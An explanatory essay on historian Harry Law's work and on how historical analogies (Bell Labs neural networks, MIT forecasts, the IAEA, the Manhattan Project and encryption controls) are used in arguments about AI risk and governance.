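# How Harry Law uses history to argue about AI risk

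## Who Harry Law is and how history enters the AI risk debate

Harry Law is a historian of science who writes mostly about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and sometimes about how governments should deal with it now. He has done doctoral research at the University of Cambridge, worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and written a newsletter called *Learning From Examples*. The name can be read as describing both what machine-learning programs do with training data and what people hope to do with history.

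People who disagree about whether advanced AI could end in catastrophe often appeal to history. Some cite panics over earlier machines, while others cite disasters nobody prepared for. Whether these appeals prove anything is partly a question for historians. Law has done academic history and has worked at one of the companies the debate is about.

### Career and writings

The Department of History and Philosophy of Science at Cambridge lists Law as a doctoral student at Fitzwilliam College, supervised by Richard Staley. His thesis is about Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and the history of AI and "complex information processing" in the late twentieth century. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, preferred that phrase to "artificial intelligence" as a name for their work. The department also lists him as a postgraduate fellow at the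 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the consequences of AI.

The same profile still lists Law at DeepMind, which is out of date. Nothing on it is dated after 2023, and the newsletter's "About" text, reprinted in the directory Newsletterly, describes him as a "former Google DeepMind researcher". The magazine Works in Progress identifies him as principal researcher at the Cosmos Institute, and the institute's *Research & Fellowships* page lists him first among its researchers. None of these biographies gives the month he left DeepMind or makes clear whether he has finished the doctorate.

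The Cosmos Institute funds AI prototypes, runs fellowships and publishes essays. Its researchers study how AI affects personal autonomy, self-government and the ways people come to know things. *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* warns that AI may "shepherd us toward ends chosen by others", which is a different concern from extinction. Law may not share all of the institute's position. He has left the laboratory but still works among people from AI labs. Several of the institute's fellows work at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one of them, Séb Krier of DeepMind, wrote with Law in 2023 about the European Union's AI Act.

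Law's newsletter, *Learning From Examples*, dates from about 2023. An early description, still on Sidestack, was "AI history, policy, governance and more." Law later called it "a history newsletter about the future", said it was about the history of knowing, and wrote that he wanted to see how "the patterns of the past shape our relationship with the future". By then it also covered Aristotle, art and fiction.

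The newsletter now looks dormant. The directories Reletter and Newsletterly both date its last post to around November 2025, though Reletter, which lists 142 issues, marks it as active and Newsletterly marks it as inactive. In that post, "Love thy robot", Law admitted he had been "a little lax" with his personal writing because of his research at Cosmos and a first child due any day. His essays have since appeared on the Cosmos Institute blog, including two in February 2026, "The Last Temptation of Claude" and "Not Even Wrong: The Problem With P(doom)". Claude is an AI model made by the company Anthropic. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and "not even wrong" is a physicists' insult for a claim too vague to test.

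These writings differ in how much they can show about Law's views. His peer-reviewed history, on computer vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and neural networks at Bell Labs, is good evidence of how he handles a past episode but a poor source for his opinion on extinction. The policy comments come closer to a position. In one, Law and Lewis Ho considered whether the "dual mandate" used in nuclear energy, to promote a technology's peaceful use and check that nobody misuses it, could carry over to AI. But a co-written comment is weaker evidence of either writer's own views. The profile that lists it also gives DeepMind as Law's employer, so he was probably writing about rules that would bind the company he worked for.

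Law writes in his own name and with the fewest constraints in his newsletter and Cosmos essays, so they are the best evidence of what he thinks. But essayists sharpen points for effect, and an essay from 2023 may not reflect his view in 2026. He has also discussed AI regulation on a podcast, *Bretton Goods*. People usually speak less carefully than they write, so where a spoken aside and a considered essay disagree, the essay is better evidence of his view.

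### The dispute over AI risk

The alarmed camp in this dispute thinks that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define the field of AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. This includes outcomes that people would survive but that would be about as bad. They also expect the danger to come more from future systems that are more capable and more general, so the fact that last year's chatbots did not kill anyone does not answer their concern. The dismissive camp thinks that catastrophic AI risk is negligible or a distraction. Those who call it a distraction argue that talk of extinction draws journalists and researchers away from disinformation, discrimination and lost income, which already hurt people who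 have little power. Someone can accept that argument and still think the probability of catastrophe is far from zero.

Many people fit neither camp. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a technology that will change a great deal, but slowly. The essay distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the products companies build on them, and diffusion, the social process by which use spreads. It finds diffusion slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. The historian Margaret O'Mara, in a piece carried by History News Network, blames hype for both the wild hopes and the desperate fears, and locates the threat in politics and commercial pressure. Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) describes a law course that offers three labels, which are still too few. An essay from the Hoover Institution rejects a different pairing,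 in which Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei represents the enthusiasts and the journalist Garrison Lovely the critics. Yet Amodei has also warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so a different classification would place him among the alarmed.

### Two ways of using the past

People who dismiss AI risk often cite Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Wiener warned in the 1950s and 1960s that thinking machines could destroy humanity. He is the subject of *The Original AI Doomer* by Pessimists Archive, a project that Freethink says reminds people of the "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic" that new technologies often meet. The argument is that a distinguished expert warned of disaster and the press took him seriously, but three-quarters of a century later his prediction has not come true, so readers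 should also discount today's experts, who sound much the same. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, lists similar scares, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, though he is arguing against hasty regulation and does not discuss extinction.

Wiener's failure shows less than it seems to. Suppose machines able to outthink people would have either a 1% or a 50% chance of bringing ruin once built. Nobody had such machines in 1960, so in either case the chance of getting through the 1960s without that ruin was close to 100%. The outcome therefore cannot help anyone choose between the two numbers. It does count against Wiener's sense of timing. A reader of the Pessimists Archive piece made a similar point, replying that Wiener's generation underestimated how hard the machines would be to build. The reader added that such a long history of warnings suggests the worry has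 grounds. That argument is weaker, since people have predicted the end of the world for other reasons for much longer.

The argument from false alarms is stronger when the alarm was about something people went on to build. If a critic predicts that a particular model will be disastrous, and a company releases it without disaster, the prediction has failed. Enough such failures should lower anyone's trust in the people who made the predictions, but the failures are only weak evidence about how dangerous a much more capable system would be.

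The alarmed camp also cites old warnings, but as ones that people heard and did not act on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a timeline of early arguments that AI might be a catastrophic risk. It begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would come to rule over people. Pessimists Archive mentions Butler as someone whose prediction failed, while the timeline presents him as the start of a line of thought that others improved for more than a century. The compiler remarks that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind. This is a reason not to read too much into the number of warnings, since later writers who got the worry from earlier ones were not making independent observations.

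A more ambitious use of history draws on past harms rather than past warnings. In January 2026 the economist James Miller published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which lists thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. Miller wrote it because fear of superintelligence is easy to dismiss as fearmongering when nobody has ever seen one. He pairs each abstract failure with past cases where a similar pattern did serious damage.

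The catalogue opens with unequal power. A smarter and better organised newcomer enters a domain and rebuilds it to suit its own ends. The earlier occupants cannot undo the changes, and any formal checks they had no longer matter. Miller's point is that the newcomer need not be a machine. He thinks fears about superintelligence extend patterns that already exist in the world.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the fears come from science fiction. It does not show how often the pattern ends badly, because Miller looked for cases of harm. To estimate that, he would also need cases in which the weaker party held on, and he agreed with a commenter that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Pessimists Archive has the opposite bias because it collects panics, which make the best stories when nothing came of them. Combining the two collections would not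 help much, since neither is close to a random sample of the past.

### Terms for arguing from history

All of these arguments are historical analogies. A *historical analogy* is an inference from a known past case to a present one, on the ground that they share relevant features. If an earlier technology had some feature and led to some outcome, and AI has the same feature, the inference that AI will lead to the same outcome is only as good as the reason for thinking that the feature caused it. For example, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and colleagues (2025) reject the view that AI models are intelligent agents. They group them instead with writing, print and Internet search, because all of these let people draw on what other people have learned. The comparison is not especially reassuring, since they say print played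 an important role in the French Revolution.

Analogies also provide models for institutions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, covers books on the history of aviation, atomic energy and a thousand years of economic struggle over technology. Law's article with Ho on the dual mandate is work of this kind.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case when predicting how it will go. The choice of class can determine the prediction before anyone has looked at AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, estimates the chance of disaster in the next case as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k disasters in n cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class is 20 feared technologies with no disasters. The estimate is then 1/22, or about 4.5%. If the class is 200 inventions with no disasters, the estimate is 1/202, or about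 0.5%. If it is 20 encounters between a weaker group and a much stronger one, 12 of which ended in ruin for the weaker, the estimate is 13/22, or about 59%. The formula is the same each time, so the dispute is about which class AI belongs in. Most of the quarrel between Pessimists Archive and Miller is about this choice.

*"This time is different" reasoning* is the claim that a new case is so unlike earlier ones that their lessons do not apply. Pessimists Archive uses the phrase to make fun of the alarmed camp. But the claim is sometimes true, and the dismissive camp can make it too. Someone who rejects Miller's precedents because software is nothing like a conquering army is also claiming that AI is different.

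*Presentism* has two nearly opposite senses. In the everyday sense, it means attending only to the present and ignoring earlier cases, as when a legislator debates AI as though no government had ever had to deal with a dangerous new technology. In the historian's sense, it means reading or judging the past through today's concepts and outcomes, as if people then were working towards the present. A historian can write a whole book about the past and still get it wrong in this way, for instance by judging the Bell Labs engineers of the 1990s on how nearly they anticipated ChatGPT, when they were working on other problems and had no idea it was coming.

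## Reading past AI research on its own terms

In 2023 Law published two articles about AI laboratories of the past, one on Bell Labs and one on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In both he avoids presentism in the historian's sense, though neither article uses the word. Each deals with something that looks familiar today, either a neural network or a forecast of human-level AI. Law asks what the people involved meant by it, what they wanted from it and what information they had.

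These questions come first because terms stay in use after their meanings change. If "neural network" meant something different in 1986, anyone who reads the old papers with today's meaning in mind will draw lessons from something that never happened. Misunderstanding people's aims can also lead to the wrong lessons. A forecast that looks foolish today may have been partly a bid for funding, in which case its failure is weaker evidence about how well experts can predict.

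Knowing more dates doesn't fix this. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a writer who complains that most people think today's language models appeared suddenly around 2017. He answers with earlier milestones: a 1943 paper on how neurons could compute logical functions, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron (an early system that learned from examples), and a famous 1986 paper on training networks. These milestones correct presentism in the everyday sense, but a list of steps towards the language model can still be presentist in the historian's sense, because it leaves out what Rosenblatt thought he was working towards. Lindquist's *Weird A.I.* (2026) argues that the builders of mid-century neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and emotion, while standard histories describe computing as a project of calculation and control. In *history* (2025), a post to an online discussion group,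 McCarty objects to an article that begins the story of the web with its inventor. He is bothered more by the choice of a starting point without regard to its context than by the missing predecessors.

### What "neural" meant at Bell Labs

In *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, Law studies a department in Holmdel, New Jersey, that built systems to read handwritten digits. He asks what describing these systems in terms of the brain achieved and what it obscured. His sources are technical papers, newspaper and trade-press interviews, promotional films from AT&T's archive and an oral history interview with Robert Lucky, a former executive.

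Law begins with AT&T's finances. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and in return the government let it sell computers. The Washington Post put AT&T's assets at about $152 billion in 1983 and $34 billion a year later. Lucky recalled that the break-up ended "blue sky thinking" at AT&T's laboratory and pushed it towards products. Two managers founded the Holmdel department in 1984, so its researchers needed to show that their work had practical uses.

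In October 1986 a Bell Labs talk, *Neural Network Chips and Applications* (1986), covered "electronic neural networks" that the Holmdel department had designed and built as hardware. One was a 22-by-22 array of thin-film resistors, and another was a 54-by-54 chip with programmable "synapses", named after the junctions between nerve cells. A reader who knows only today's neural networks, which are mostly software running on general-purpose chips, would probably picture something else. The department later trained networks on examples, as people do now, but it also kept designing special chips to run them.

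The examples came from the US Postal Service. In 1988 the group tested a system on digits from more than 10,000 images and reported that it misread 6% of them. The group estimated that people misread 2.5%. The next year Yann LeCun and colleagues reduced the error rate to 5% using backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the strength of its connections. By 1990 the rate was 3.4%, on 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

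Researchers and journalists described these results in terms of the brain. The group compared filters inside one network with the feature detectors in animals' visual systems. LeCun called a technique for deleting surplus connections "optimal brain damage". In 1991, a journalist at R & D Magazine wrote that neural networks "think like you and me".

Law's main claim is that this language hid a lot of human work. Before a network received a digit, the Postal Service had collected, sorted and photographed the envelopes. Its contractors at the State University of New York had worked out how to split each ZIP code into single digits, and the researchers had removed stray marks and scaled every image to the same size. People also had to help afterwards. Craig Nohl of Bell Labs told the San Francisco Chronicle in 1993 that the computer sent about a quarter of handwritten ZIP codes to a person without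 attempting them, because the writing was too sloppy.

Those people mattered because the error rates are for single digits, and a basic ZIP code has five. If a network misreads 3.4% of digits and its mistakes are independent, it reads all five correctly about 84% of the time (0.966⁵), so nearly one code in six would contain a mistake. The true figure was probably lower, since mistakes cluster in bad handwriting, but a post office still could not rely on the laboratory error rate alone.

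Law borrows the idea of a "proxy" from the historian Dylan Mulvin to explain how such a number came to seem impressive. A proxy stands in for a part of the world so that people can study it. Cleaned-up digits from envelopes stood in for all the ways people write numbers, and the network that could read them then stood in for the brain. The early commercial uses were also within AT&T, which used the technology to search its technical publications and process its service orders. The group counted character recognition among the most successful applications of neural networks.

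The evidence for hidden labour is good, but "hidden" may be too strong. Nohl told a newspaper about the human sorters. Law also presents the group as describing its image cleaning as "minimal preprocessing" and later admitting that splitting up the digits was a "very difficult problem", but his footnotes cite the same page of the same 1989 article for both phrases. If the footnotes are right, the researchers told careful readers about the difficulty from the start, and the press and the company's publicists left it out.

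Some people were also serious when they compared neural networks to brains. Johnson, in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S.*, wrote in The Scientist that the approach worked by "duplicating the neural structure of the brain". Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported hopes that such computers would help explain how the brain works. John Denker of Bell Labs called the brain an "organic computer", but he attacked people who promoted neural networks as a "general problem solver". He seems to have believed in the comparison and thought others were overselling it.

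Today's critics often want to replace the old vocabulary. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who would have preferred "applied statistics" to "artificial intelligence". Replacing the old terms might make current discussion clearer, but historians would lose evidence, because the choice of "neural" is one of the few traces of what the Holmdel group hoped for and what AT&T thought would sell.

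Hindsight can also make a forecast look better founded than it was. In 1993 the San Francisco Chronicle predicted that the "intelligence" of chips would increase ten-thousand-fold, until they began to approach the complexity of the brain. Law criticizes the underlying assumption that building intelligence is a matter of making the same hardware bigger and faster. Much larger neural networks have since done far more than read digits, but that doesn't show the newspaper had foresight. Its reporter had seen chips that read a thousand characters a second and passed the hard ones to a clerk, and the forecast went well beyond that evidence.

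### What MIT's forecasts were for

Law's other article, *Computer vision* (2023), is about how computer scientists at MIT in the 1960s used visions of the future to influence which research got done. The title refers to these visions, and the article has little to do with machines that see.

Law's central term is "sociotechnical imaginary", from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. It means a shared picture of a future society, usually a desirable one, that people build into their technological projects. Jasanoff applied the idea mainly to governments, which use grand projects to show citizens what the nation could become. Law argues that scientists who depended on the government could also use their projects to show it what the nation could become.

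MIT's scientists depended on federal money. Sponsored research paid for about 80% of the university's operating budget in the 1960s, and in 1969 federal agencies provided 96% of that research money. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a defence funding body, gave $2 million to start Project MAC, MIT's computing programme, in 1963. Law argues that military sponsors wanted to set the agenda, and that researchers regained some control by persuading the public and the sponsors that a particular future was coming and that MIT's methods were the way to reach it.

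He finds them doing this on television, in magazines and in film. In 1963 Fernando Corbató went on the university's own programme, *MIT Science Reporter*, to explain time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. He presented time-sharing, which his own laboratory was building, as necessary for ordinary people to use computers. Marvin Minsky, the best-known AI researcher at MIT, advised on HAL 9000, the talking computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Law calls HAL a "diegetic prototype", a fictional technology that makes audiences feel it could work in reality because they see it work in the story. At the time, Minsky was saying that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

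Law reads that forecast as part of a campaign, though readers today will see it as a failed prediction. He writes that MIT's visions of the future were meant to shape how people saw computing in the 1960s "rather than accurately predict its future". That explains why the forecasts were so public and confident, and why they favoured symbolic AI, the approach based on hand-written rules that Minsky preferred. But "rather than" wrongly implies that Minsky had to choose between the two. He could have wanted the money and believed the forecast, and elsewhere in the article Law says he did believe it.

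Law also has better evidence that researchers tried to exert influence than that they succeeded. He shows them promoting futures that suited them, but he gives no case in which ARPA changed a grant because of a film or a broadcast. According to the article's abstract, they exerted influence "covertly", which is an odd word given that they appeared on television. The word fits better if they hid their motives, but a historian would want private letters or memos to show that, and Law relies mostly on published material.

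Law is more persuasive on the quarrel between symbolic AI and neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of the kind of network Rosenblatt had built, and many people think it turned researchers away from neural networks for years. Law discusses the book alongside Minsky's appearances in the press, where Minsky promoted the kind of machines symbolic methods were supposed to produce. Knowing how the quarrel ended makes it hard to follow. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) starts from the argument that once a scientific controversy closes, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its views sound plausible. Neural networks were the losing side in 1970, and now they dominate the field. A historian who judged the quarrel by its outcome would have had to change sides since then, without learning anything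 new about what Minsky or Rosenblatt knew.

### Early warnings in their setting

The MIT article also contains an early warning about machines. In Scientific American in 1966, Minsky wrote that having "intellectually superior beings" on earth would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of them. Law places the warning in the context of Minsky's wider argument that general machine intelligence was feasible and useful, given suitable safeguards. Saying that the machines might be hard to control also implied that they would be very powerful, which helped his case for building them. Without that context, the passage looks like a founder of the field anticipating today's worries about losing control of AI.

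Law treats HAL similarly. Critics have taken the computer's murder of its crew as a sign that the film-makers were hostile to machines. Stanley Kubrick, the director, told Playboy in 1968 that he wasn't, and Law concludes that the film's warning was about people failing to manage their partnership with computers. This is evidence of what Kubrick and Minsky intended, but audiences may have taken a simpler message from the film.

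Norbert Wiener's warnings, which neither article discusses, would benefit from the same treatment. Pessimists Archive describes him as a pioneer of AI, "or as he called it 'Cybernetics'". But cybernetics was not only about machines, and Wiener also wrote about his worries over the nuclear arms race and technological change that took no account of human welfare. Burden et al. link a present concern to older ones, calling the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) a "refinement" of fears found in *Frankenstein* and in Samuel Butler.

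If Wiener was forecasting today's AI, the natural question is whether he was right, and people who dismiss AI risk and people alarmed by it can both cite him in support. But if he was writing about automation in an arms race, a fair assessment has to include how governments and companies used automatic systems in his own time. His remarks about machines that learn may still apply to AI, but anyone who applies them has to argue for the connection, because resemblance isn't enough to establish it.

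### Whether this leaves any lessons

Reading past research only on its own terms makes it hard to draw lessons from it, because people choose lessons for present purposes. If a historian may describe Bell Labs in 1990 only in terms its staff would have recognised, the description seems to offer no lessons for people today, and historians who followed this rule most strictly would be the least useful.

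Law doesn't answer this objection in either article, and he doesn't meet the strict standard himself. His interest in postal clerks owes a lot to recent writing about the low-paid workers behind today's AI systems, including Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019), which he cites. A Bell Labs manager in 1990 would more likely have asked about error rates than about the clerks.

Historians usually reply that present concerns may shape the question as long as they don't determine the answer. The question of who did the work comes from the 2020s, but the answer had to come from records of the 1980s and 1990s, which could have shown that the networks needed hardly any help. On this view, presentism in the historian's sense is the mistake of fixing the answer in advance.

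The lesson then has to be put in terms that fit both periods. A historical review for the Royal Society makes this point about the word "technology", warning that without a sound definition people risk "false and superficial equivalences" between, say, AI and the microscope. The argument "Neural networks were oversold in 1990, so they are oversold now" depends on a shared name. A better lesson from Bell Labs is that an accuracy figure can depend on people who prepare the data beforehand and deal with the failures afterwards. Anyone can check whether that is true of a new system. *An introduction to the history of AI*, by Ali, Dick and colleagues, similarly distinguishes how people have imagined or sold AI systems from what the systems did. Richard Staley, Law's doctoral supervisor, is one of its co-authors.

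Some lessons require a historian to set hindsight aside. *The History of Technology is Most Relevant*, an essay prompted by a conference of historians of technology, describes the subject as the history of people "blinking in amazement" at a new thing and trying to decide whether to buy it, invest in it or regulate it. People facing AI are in that position now. To learn from those who were in it before, a reader has to recover how uncertain they were, and knowing what happened next makes that harder. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, also argue that people who work in machine learning can benefit practically from its history, which they tend to treat as a collection of curiosities.

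The historians' reply works less well for questions about how often something happens. Judging how reliable experts' forecasts of AI have been takes hindsight, because it means comparing their predictions with what happened. Context can show what a forecast meant and how seriously its author intended it, which affects whether it should be counted, but it can't change whether the forecast came true. Minsky expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation, and it wasn't, regardless of what he hoped to get from ARPA by saying so.

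## Testing historical analogies and claims that AI is unprecedented

A lesson can be accurate about the past and still not apply to AI. A historical analogy holds only if the features the two cases share caused the historical outcome, and people rarely state that premise.

Genetic engineering shows how an analogy can go wrong. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that modified microbes could spread and cause cancer. Biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could continue under restrictions. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, treats the pause as a success that laboratories everywhere respected. AI researchers have also raised alarms about their own work,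 so by analogy a pause in AI research should hold too. But when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for one in an open letter in 2023, companies ignored it, as did many of the people who had signed it.

Vermeer thinks the biologists' pause held because they were a small community who agreed about the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. AI researchers had no such agreement. Later events in genetics support this explanation. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from embryos whose DNA he had edited. Some scientists called for another worldwide moratorium, but this time many of their leading colleagues thought it unnecessary. By then more people had a stake in the research, there was more money in it, and much of the argument was about ethics. The two episodes differ in other ways too, but we can learn more about why the first pause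 held by comparing them than by studying Asilomar alone.

An analogy can also mislead because someone picked the case to suit a conclusion. In *False Parallels*, Finn (2025) discusses claims that ChatGPT is simply the new calculator and that image generators are like the camera. People sometimes use such comparisons to argue for caution, but Finn finds that they often use them to make adopting AI seem normal, and that industry leaders use them to make it seem inevitable. She thinks historians should offer better comparisons instead of dismissing the habit of making them. One way is to decide first what the outcome depended on, then look for cases with the same features that ended differently.

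A difference between AI and an earlier technology counts against an analogy only if the outcome depended on that difference. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no precedent closely matches AI across more than fifty features relevant to governing it. That is surely true, but no two technologies would match that closely, so the lack of a match isn't enough to refute an analogy.

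### The dual mandate

Law and Ho considered the dual mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. It grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a proposal that US President Dwight Eisenhower made to the United Nations in 1953, and governments set it up in 1957.

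The arrangement is attractive because countries get something in return for accepting inspectors, whereas an agency that could only forbid things would have less to offer them. Vermeer suggests that an AI version should assure countries that they can benefit from the technology without building their own research infrastructure, which might add to the danger.

Law and Ho are cautious about how much of the nuclear precedent applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including theirs. According to Hatz, they draw on the political situation around Eisenhower's speech and, like some other writers, stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material because it is diffuse and changes quickly. She also says they think it would be wrong to copy any single existing institution. On that view,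 the bargain might apply to AI even if the agency's inspection methods did not.

The bargain's success in the nuclear case is less clear than its popularity as a model suggests. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. But the IAEA was not solely responsible for this, since governments also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and later agreed to restrict trade in nuclear materials and missiles. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced much of the system that now restrains them. So the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear technology may have made its policing harder, and an AI agency that spread powerful models to win support for its inspections could have the same problem.

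Eisenhower also had other motives. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, describes his proposal as partly an attempt to make nuclear development look legitimate and draw public attention away from its military side. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. Röhrlich's history is a reason to ask what else the people proposing such an agency for AI hope to gain from it.

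The strength of the comparison depends on which part of AI corresponds to uranium. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chips that companies use to train large models. These are also scarce, and few firms can make them, so the analogy holds fairly well on scarcity. It would be weaker if people learned to build dangerous models on ordinary computers, a possibility Vermeer raises.

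Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its hardware, think inspectors would have more trouble detecting chips than uranium because chips aren't radioactive. Even after finding a warehouse full of chips, inspectors would need to know what the owner was computing. But Hatz also describes Baker's study of how countries have verified nuclear arms agreements. Baker thinks the problems with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have coped with, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

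Some supposed differences between nuclear technology and AI also turn out to be false. Röhrlich argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were about where the line was between peaceful and dangerous uses, a line that people often say is clear for nuclear technology and missing for AI. Governments had to negotiate that line, and they might be able to do the same for AI.

The analogy is weakest on copying. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Someone who steals the weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them on, whereas a stolen supply of uranium is enough for only a fixed number of bombs. The owner may not notice the theft because the original file is still there, and an agency that monitors chips could miss it too, even if its count were perfect.

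Encryption software is a better precedent for model weights. The US government classed it as a munition and restricted its export into the late 1990s. Vermeer thinks these controls very probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but people who badly wanted it still got it. The controls also seem to have cost American companies sales. To comply, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes from this practice in 2023. This suggests that an AI agency would have to do much of its work before a company released a model's weights or someone stole them.

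Law and Ho seem right not to want a copy of the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) would drop the comparison altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, they say that likening the threat from AI to nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, urges supporters of the model to consider its limits. One limit that Hatz finds in the literature is the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules.

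Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful without resembling AI, because it gives people a vocabulary for talking about deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings about what will fail. This is right about inspections, where it is useful to learn that a method won't transfer. But other warnings depend on the two cases being similar. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and infer that countries will also reject AI agreements that lock in a rival's lead. That inference is plausible, but only because governments competing over AI seem to care about relative power much as the Soviet government did.

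In 2026 no international body inspects AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with governments, companies, academics and campaigners taking part. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Before the meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that governments negotiate a roadmap to set up a common way of evaluating the most advanced models and link governance to fairer access to the technology, which is close to a dual mandate. Röhrlich's account of the IAEA suggests that such negotiations could be slow and end in compromise. Creating the agency took more than a decade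 after the Second World War, and governments adopted the rules they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

Some people take a different lesson from nuclear history and call for a new Manhattan Project, modelled on the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. They reason that a government once gathered enough money and talent to solve a very hard problem in a few years, so it could do the same with AI or making AI safe.

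The Manhattan Project had an unusually clear goal. Physicists had known about nuclear fission since 1938, and when they tested a bomb in July 1945, the explosion showed that it worked. Nobody has an equally decisive test for whether a very capable AI system is safe, so a crash programme might spend its money without anyone knowing whether it had finished. The comparison works better for a narrower goal, such as building a computing centre of a given size. It also suffers from selection bias, because people are unlikely to cite crash programmes that failed.

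The Manhattan Project's success didn't give the United States the lasting monopoly that some of its policymakers expected, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who has studied the project as a precedent for AI, attributes this partly to spying. Ord concludes that a leading AI team shouldn't put off its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind even if its secrecy matched that of Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory. Critics of nuclear analogies point out that this conclusion rests on one case. But it depends only on secrets leaking and rivals wanting them, and both seem at least as likely with AI.

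### RAND's four precedents

While Law and Ho examine one institution, Vermeer compares four technologies and asks which features shaped how governments dealt with them. His classification, slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
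| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then matches possible kinds of AI to these cases. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the IAEA might suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards by consensus, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer suggests using scientific bodies like those that helped govern genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

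This method is better than arguing over which single technology AI resembles, because it makes clear what evidence would change the answer. It still requires some judgement. Genetic engineering counts as having no military use only because Vermeer leaves out biological weapons, which he treats as a separate technology with its own international ban. Including them would give a different precedent, even though much of the science is the same. Four cases are also too few to show which features mattered most.

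Like Law and Ho, Vermeer refuses to pick one historical template for AI, which he says is like "all these examples, and none of them". Governments can use the method to decide what to do if AI has certain features, but they have to study AI itself to find out whether it does. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore draw different advice from the same table.

### When this time may be different

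All of this work assumes that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to be useful, which people who think AI is unprecedented may reject. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues against their view. ITIF points out that two centuries of great inventions did not bring widespread job losses or social instability, but that this record is much less reassuring if AI is unlike anything before it. ITIF finds that the evidence doesn't support the claim that AI is unique, and thinks this claim drives much of the demand for strict regulation.

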